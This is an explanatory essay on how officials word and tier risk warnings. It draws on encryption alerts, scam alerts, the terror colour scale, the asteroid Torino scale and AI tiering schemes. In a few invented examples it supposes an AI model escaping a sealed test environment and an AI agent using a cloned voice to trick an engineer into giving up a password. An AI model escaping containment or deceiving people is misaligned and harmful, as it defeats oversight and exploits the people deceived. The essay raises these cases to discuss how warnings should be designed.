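The research on fear appeals gives the panel a good argument against statements like "too late to avoid." Such a statement is the opposite of an efficacy statement because it leaves people with nothing useful to do. It is also far more certain than any evidence allows. Coxon gave little reasoning for his 10%, but others could at least dispute the number.

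But people can criticise apocalyptic language without thinking the danger is small. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. He also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which discusses at length how incomplete the evidence is. He thinks the risk is uncertain but serious enough to act on, a view that can be stated without apocalyptic language. If the panel's advice led officials to stop mentioning extinction, they would be understating a risk that many researchers take seriously, and the public could hold that against them later.

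American officials tried to combine urgency with calm in December 2026. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cyber bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

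The NSA had reasons to hurry that didn't depend on an immediate threat. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. A spy who records a diplomatic cable now can read it in ten years if the encryption has failed by then. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers also expected the attacks to improve. So a month's delay can do serious harm even if the chance of disaster that month is tiny.

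Other agencies also tried to keep the warning in proportion. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it had assessed newly published AI research on cryptography and remained confident in its standards. The Record reported that Britain's cyber agency said this research was separate from the unpublished discoveries behind the American warning.

Government warnings about encryption confused people. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. The phrase "some cryptographic systems" probably added to the confusion, because readers couldn't tell whether it included their bank's. Officials may have had a good reason to be vague, since naming the weak systems would help attackers. But they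 could have told households that they needn't do anything, and agencies with long-lived secrets that they should start replacing equipment, without revealing which systems were weak.

The agencies were right to state the size of the immediate danger separately from the need to act quickly. Most AI warnings combine the two, so anyone who wants fast action has to claim that disaster is near.

### Rewriting an alert

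The points above can be applied to a voice-cloning alert. The inflated version below is invented, but McAfee popularized its first two claims in 2023.

| | Inflated alert | Rewritten alert |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Protect your family. Lock down your social media, agree on a password and monitor your identity. | If a relative calls in trouble and asks for money, hang up and ring them on a number you already have. This works however good the fake is. |
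| Frequency | AI voice scams have hit one in four adults. | In 2025, Americans reported losing just over $5 million to callers posing as relatives in trouble. That is about $1 in every $4,000 they reported losing to internet crime. |
| Evidence | Criminals need just three seconds of audio. | The figures come from complaints to the FBI. Scammers can copy a voice from a short recording. |
| Uncertainty | | Many victims don't report these scams, so the real losses are probably higher. We don't know how many of the callers used AI. |

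The rewritten alert puts the action first, for readers who stop after one sentence. It contains one instruction, which people need to follow only when such a call comes, and explains why following it works. It leaves out the number of seconds because that doesn't affect what people should do.

The frequency line is the weakest part. Dollars lost are a poor measure of how many calls people receive, since most people who hang up lose nothing. An agency that knew how many people in 100,000 had received such a call should use that figure instead. A range would also be better than "probably higher", because people lose much less trust when uncertainty is given as a range than when it is put into words. But nobody has a good estimate of the unreported losses, so officials would have to invent the range, and that would be another exaggeration.

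Some readers will see the $5 million and decide not to worry. Stating the frequency should still do little harm here, because hanging up takes so little effort. An agency could check by sending each version to a random half of its mailing list and asking people a month later what they would do if they got such a call. If the honest alert did much worse, the agency could drop the comparison with other crimes and keep the instruction, since leaving out a statistic is better than making one up.

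### When a warning fails

Even after a well-worded warning, the harm often won't happen. If an agency honestly estimated a 25% chance of a wave of scam calls and none came, it should explain what it saw, why it warned and whether the danger has passed. It shouldn't apologise, because that would teach people that every false alarm is a mistake. If it overstated the danger, it should say so and give the right figure, because explaining away the exaggeration would make it look evasive.

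A correction for the "one in four" claim could read: "In 2023 we said AI voice scams had affected one in four adults. Only one in ten said a scammer had targeted them, and people often can't tell whether a caller used AI. The true figure may be much lower." The agency should send this to everyone who got the original and put it at the top of the old page, because other organisations will keep copying that page for years. The paper on the CDC experiment similarly recommends that health authorities openly document important changes to their messages.

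A correction to an inflated scam alert may cause the loss of trust it is meant to repair, because most people never notice the exaggeration. An agency that stays quiet might avoid that loss, but it leaves people making decisions with a false number. It also can't control whether a journalist or a rival expert finds the error first, which would give people reason to suspect a cover-up as well as a mistake.

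Some people blame missing information for their distrust. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that the way scientists and politicians communicated about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt that key information was missing, including information about harms and uncertainties. People aren't always right about why they distrust something, and these respondents may have been looking for respectable reasons, but officials can still address their complaint.

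Agencies should also publish a record of all their warnings, with the probability they gave and what happened. Suppose an agency issued 40 alerts, each giving a 25% chance of a wave of calls, and 9 waves followed. The other 31 alerts were false alarms, but a well-calibrated agency would expect about 10 waves, so 9 is a good result. If the agency had given a 70% chance each time, it should have seen about 28 waves, and 9 would be strong evidence that it had overstated the risk. A count of false alarms can't distinguish these cases, because it would be 31 in both.

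The record must be fairly long to show whether an agency's probabilities are well calibrated. If an agency issues 40 alerts, each giving a 25% chance of a wave, anything from 5 to 15 waves would be consistent with good calibration. Agencies should therefore start keeping the record before anyone accuses them of raising false alarms. They should also include the events they missed, because otherwise they could improve their score by not issuing warnings.

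AI companies and scientific panels could keep such a record for smaller predictions about events that would come before a catastrophe, though nobody can keep one for human extinction. A company that fears its models will soon break out of test environments could publish the chance of this happening by a given date, then report whether it did.

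## How should officials separate everyday alerts from warnings of catastrophe?

Even if an agency words every alert carefully, people may be unable to tell a small AI danger from an enormous one, because both reach them as "AI warnings". Officials can separate the two in several ways, each of which helps with a different problem.

| Measure | What it does | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
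| Separate scales for likelihood and severity | Tells people in advance that a terrible event probably won't happen | False alarms |
| Distinct wording and design | Stops a serious warning from looking like a routine one | Habituation |
| Different issuers and channels | Lets people lose patience with one kind of warning and still hear the other | Spillover |
| Published rules for raising and lowering a level | Lets outsiders check why officials warned | False alarms that look like dishonesty |

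Likelihood and severity need separate scales because a single score can make dangers that call for different responses look the same. A 50% chance of 20 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths. The first danger calls for ambulances and the second for research and safeguards. A warning about the second will almost certainly look like a false alarm. If officials label both "orange", people won't know from the label what to expect or what to do.

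Mobile phones already separate alerts by type. The American phone alert system began with separate categories for messages from the president, imminent threats and missing children. Subscribers could block all but the president's messages, according to GantNews. Someone woken too often by missing-children alerts could therefore silence them and still receive the president's messages, which were meant for a national emergency.

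### Five colours for terrorism

In March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, the US government introduced a colour-coded scale of terrorist threat. It ran from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). Each colour was meant to reflect both the probability of an attack and its gravity, according to the Columbus, Georgia Office of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System*. An orange alert could therefore mean that a small bombing was likely, or that a huge one was possible but unlikely.

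In practice the government used little of the scale. It never lowered the level to green or blue, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, so yellow, officially "elevated", became the normal level. Between 2002 and 2005 officials raised the level from yellow to orange and lowered it again seven times, the last two times only for particular industries. They used red once, for three days in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain. Afterwards they left all air travel at orange, and DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still listed it at orange in November 2010.

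The colours also came with little advice. In August 2009 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) recommended that everyone have an emergency kit and a family plan, stay vigilant and report suspicious activity. This advice is sensible at any threat level, so a change of colour gave people nothing new to do. The Transparency Policy Project judged the warnings too vague to give officials, businesses or citizens a reason to take precautions.

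In 2009 a government task force reviewed the scale and found "at best" indifference and "at worst" a "disturbing lack of public confidence", as Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009) reports. Fran Townsend, who co-chaired the task force, said the scale had failed with the general public but had worked reasonably well for police, firefighters and other first responders, who knew what each level required of them.

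Townsend presented these findings at a meeting recorded in the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). Harold Schaitberger, a council member, said he thought New York, Washington and probably most big cities had been in "a permanent orange" since 2001, and that this undermined the importance of the level. Judge William Webster, the other co-chair, replied that he thought most of the country was still at yellow. Few other Americans can have been following the scale if the council that advised on it had to discuss the current level.

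The task force reported its members' judgement and did not measure how people responded to the colours. Its findings also can't separate habituation, in which people stop noticing yellow because it never changes, from a cry-wolf effect, in which they stop believing orange because no attack follows.

### Alerts that expire

The task force split evenly over whether to keep the colours, but all its members agreed on major reforms. They wanted officials to aim alerts at the places or industries under threat, advise specific actions, lower the level as soon as possible and explain afterwards what had happened. Webster said that anyone who wanted to keep a level raised should have to justify it.

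In 2011 DHS replaced its colour-coded threat levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains that the new alerts carry an expiry date, which officials can extend. Officials therefore no longer have to take the political risk of lowering a threat level to end a warning, because an alert lapses unless they renew it.

Officials can keep renewing an alert that has an expiry date, though. In 2015 DHS began issuing bulletins, a milder kind of message, to describe the general terrorist threat. It issued one in May 2017 and another in November that ran until the following May. The November bulletin (DHS, 2017) described a "generational fight" against terrorists, which doesn't fit well with a six-month expiry date. These bulletins served much the same purpose as the permanent yellow alert.

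DHS later had the opposite problem. A bulletin expired in November 2023, and DHS published no new one until 22 June 2025, the day after the United States attacked Iran, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025). When a larger war with Iran began in February 2026, DHS had issued no alert by the second day. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) called the silence hard to justify. Officials may have had no specific threat to report, but the public couldn't tell that from indecision. An agency that rarely warns should therefore say when it has looked at a danger and decided not to warn.

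### Rewording the asteroid scale

Astronomers adopted the Torino scale in 1999 to rate the danger from asteroids and comets. It runs from 0, for virtually no chance of a collision, to 10, for a certain global catastrophe. Like the terrorism colours, it combines probability and size in one rating, but unlike them it normally stays at the bottom. Only two asteroids had risen above level 1 before 2024, according to *2024 YR4* (2026). One spent three months at level 2 in 2006, and the other, Apophis, spent less than a week at level 4 in December 2004.

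Even so, the scale frightened people. Its original wording described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's work on near-Earth objects, thought the warnings had also damaged the programme's credibility. He told Astronomy, for its article *Impact risk scale revised*, that "what the general public sees is that NASA predicts an impact" and then withdraws the prediction the next day.

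In 2005 astronomers announced new wording that described the same levels as "meriting attention by astronomers". They did not change the calculations, according to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*. They also stressed in the new text that further tracking would almost always lower the level to 0.

The new words were more accurate than the old ones, though the change could look like playing down a danger. At level 2, only people with telescopes had anything to do. The revision made clear to each audience whether the warning was meant for them, which the terrorism colours never did. Astronomers also considered keeping possible collisions secret until they were sure, but firmly rejected the idea.

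### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The new wording got its most public test 20 years later, after astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, is the source for the dates and odds below.

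| Date | Chance of impact in 2032 | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% | 1 |
| 28 January 2025 | 1.2% | 3 |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | 3 |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | 0 |

The 3.1% peak was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The next day the probability fell to 1.5%.

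Journalists kept asking why the estimated chance of impact changed. The estimate can change as observations improve, even though the asteroid stays on the same path. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 100 Earths long that includes Earth. The chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If more observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. If the estimates are well calibrated, an asteroid at 1% has up to a one in three chance of reaching 3% before the question is settled, so a rise of that size shouldn't surprise anyone.

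But rising odds do surprise people. WorldAtlas observes that the public tends to hear "odds went up" as "danger is growing". NASA's orbit specialists had simulated how the odds might develop, and one of them wrote in January that they could reach 4–5% before, he hoped, falling to zero. Telling the public this at the start would have made the rise look like part of the process. AI companies and safety institutes could likewise say, before they test a model, which results would make them more worried and which would reassure them.

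Rules written years earlier required two notifications once the chance of impact passed 1%. NASA had to notify other US agencies, and an international network of astronomers had to notify the United Nations, which it had never done before outside an exercise. Nobody had to judge whether the asteroid was alarming enough to report. The European Space Agency also advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact is a 99% chance of a miss.

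Astronomers weren't completely open, however. Patrick Michel, who leads a European mission on deflecting asteroids, said that stopping 2024 YR4 in the time available would have left no room for error. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* quotes him as saying, "This is effectively something we didn't really say to the public". He and his colleagues held it back because they were fairly sure the risk would disappear, and it did. If it hadn't, people would have learned that experts had withheld the worst part, and the research on nuclear managers suggests that hiding a real danger damages trust far more than an open false alarm.

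### Did the asteroid cost anyone's trust?

Borzych calls the episode "generally a public relations success", based on how openly and accurately the space agencies released information and on a review of press coverage. The assessment doesn't include a survey of whether people trusted the agencies afterwards. Carson Fuls, who directs an asteroid survey in Arizona, was less satisfied and thought the coverage had caused real fear that would be hard to undo.

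Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, surveyed people in the United States and Britain before the asteroid was discovered. They found very high trust in scientists on this subject, and the people who trusted scientists most had the most accurate idea of how unlikely an impact was. Repeating those questions in March 2025 would have shown whether a famous false alarm lowered that trust, but no published survey seems to have done so. Wier and McAleavy (2026), in *Preparedness Stakeholder Perception of Near-Earth Object Risk*, say that research on how the public sees asteroid risk is limited, and their own interviews don't begin until spring 2027.

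Asteroids now reach level 1 two or three times a year, and some of the experts Borzych interviewed expect new telescopes to raise that to once a month. The public took one false alarm calmly, but people may stop noticing the scale if level 1 ratings become routine.

### Describing the damage

Weather services have also tried to separate routine warnings from serious ones by using *impact-based warnings*, which describe a storm's likely effects, such as fallen trees and blocked roads, as well as its wind speed. Britain's Met Office chooses between yellow, amber and red using a grid of likelihood and impact. It shows the public which square of the grid applies, so readers can check whether a yellow warning means that minor disruption is likely or that severe disruption is possible.

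In an experiment in New Zealand, Sally Potter and colleagues compared an impact-based storm warning with a conventional one. People who read about the impacts took the threat more seriously and understood it better, but they were no more likely to say they would take precautions. Describing the damage therefore seems to help people tell a bad storm from an ordinary one, but a warning still has to include an instruction, as the road-salting experiment also suggested. The participants were responding to an imaginary storm and had not yet grown used to the new format.

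In a related proposal, volcano researchers Ardid and colleagues suggest presenting alerts as signs of raised risk rather than predictions of an eruption, much as officials use fire-danger signs to urge campers to be careful without implying that the forest is about to burn.

### Tiers for AI

Governments and companies already sort AI risks into tiers, but mainly for regulators and developers. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and labels others "high-risk", including software that screens job applicants. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has a "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities and a "Critical" one above it. Anthropic uses numbered AI Safety Levels to decide how heavily to protect a model. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, distinguishes AI hazards, which could cause harm, from AI incidents, which have caused it.

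None of these schemes was designed to warn the public, and there doesn't seem to be an AI equivalent of the Torino scale or the Met Office's grid. The labels make sense to the people who work with them, just as the terrorism colours made sense to firefighters, but they could easily confuse people who see them in the news. The EU's "high-risk" can mean a program that unfairly rejects a job application, while OpenAI's "High" can mean a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

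In a public scheme, officials would need to answer the same few questions about every danger, but they would not need a new number or colour. The three cases below are invented.

| | Scam report | Chatbot fault | Dangerous-capability finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 200 families in one city report calls from cloned voices in a week | A chatbot gives the wrong dose of a children's medicine in 3 of 100 tests | A new model breaks out of a sealed test environment in 4 of 50 attempts |
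| Likelihood | Already happening, to about 1 household in 2,000 | About 3% of similar questions | 8% of attempts in the test; chance of a catastrophe unknown |
| Severity | A family loses its savings | A child becomes seriously ill or dies | From a minor hack to large-scale, irreversible harm |
| Issuer | Police or consumer agency | Medicines regulator | Independent scientific panel or safety institute |
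| Action for the public | Hang up and ring the relative back | Check the dose on the packet or with a pharmacist | None |
| Action for others | Banks delay large transfers | The company blocks dosage answers until it fixes the fault | The company delays release; regulators inspect the safeguards |
| When the warning ends | Four weeks with fewer than 20 reports each | The corrected chatbot passes 1,000 new tests | Outside testers can no longer make the model escape |

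Combining these rows into a single score would lose most of the information. The scam is the most certain of the three and the least deadly. If parents asked the chatbot 10,000 such questions, about 300 of the answers would give a wrong dose. A system with only two categories, "everyday" and "catastrophic", would still group this fault with the wrong train times, because it sounds like a trivial everyday matter.

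The third column needs the most careful wording. A headline writer could turn 8% into "8% chance of AI escape", but the figure describes 50 attempts in one test, not the chance of anything happening in the world. The panel should say that it can't estimate the chance of catastrophe and explain why the finding still justifies a delay. It should also say that households don't need to do anything. The asteroid scale's revised wording served the same purpose by calling for attention from astronomers.

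The end dates for warnings are imperfect too, because a chatbot that gets 1,000 answers right in a row could still be wrong up to about 3 times in 1,000. The regulator should publish that figure when it ends the warning, so that people don't take a later mistake as proof that the regulator lied.

### What separation can hide

Small dangers can be early signs of large ones. A criminal can use a cloned voice to steal money from a grandmother, and an AI agent could use the same tool to trick an engineer into revealing a password. If the police record the first case as fraud and never tell the AI safety institute, the institute may miss the second.

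Something like this happened with 2024 YR4. Larry Denneau, the astronomer who reported the discovery, didn't know at the time that the asteroid was unusual. The operators of NASA's Goldstone radar in California learned of its importance too late to observe it. Borzych reports that a radar measurement in the first days might have kept the asteroid from being rated even at level 1, although the holidays made that unlikely. Astronomers had an alert system, but the radar operators weren't on it. NASA and its partners have since been testing a shared channel that tells more of them when an asteroid reaches level 1.

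AI agencies could do the same by issuing everyday and catastrophic warnings separately while pooling the reports behind them. They would also need a rule for moving a case from one category to the other. For example, police could pass on any scam in which an AI system seems to have chosen its own victims.

### Levels that never come down

Middle alert levels are the most likely to become permanent because, as with the Y2K repairs, officials risk far more blame for doing too little than for doing too much. Fixed rules help, and Ardid and colleagues tested one on past recordings from the New Zealand volcano Whakaari. Their computer forecast changed too quickly to use directly, so the rule started an alert when the forecast passed a threshold and ended it only after the forecast had stayed below that threshold for five days. Between 2015 and 2020, the volcano would have been under warning on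 118 of 1,645 days (7.2%), including the period before the fatal eruption of December 2019. That is a much better balance than a permanent orange alert, though the researchers chose their settings knowing when the eruptions had happened.

This solution won't work as well for AI. A volcano calms down, but an AI model that can break into computers keeps that ability, and its successor will probably be better at it. An accurate "AI threat level" might only ever rise, until it stayed near its maximum like the Doomsday Clock. Officials would do better to tie each warning to a particular model, scam or fault, which somebody can fix or withdraw, than to set a general level. They could describe the broader risk in a yearly report.

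### Companies and headlines

Officials can keep their own everyday alerts separate from their warnings of catastrophe, but they can't make anyone else do so. An amateur scientist published a fairly accurate map of where the asteroid 2024 YR4 might land. A newspaper redrew the path to cross several countries that weren't on the original map, and smaller papers copied the mistake. NASA had kept such maps off its website because it thought they were premature.

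Astronomers still had more control over their message than AI officials will have. Three centres calculated the odds, checked one another's data and published results that anyone could compare. Most news outlets then reported the risk as small but real. AI companies compete with one another, run many of the most important tests themselves and choose their own terms for the results, so one company may call a finding "critical" while another barely mentions a worse one.

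A government could require companies to report dangerous findings in a common format, with the likelihood, severity and advised action on separate lines. It couldn't stop a chief executive from publicly predicting catastrophe, and it shouldn't try, since the prediction might be right. But it could publish its own assessment of the same finding within a day or two. Reporters on deadline tend to use whatever figures they can find, and at present the company is often the only source.
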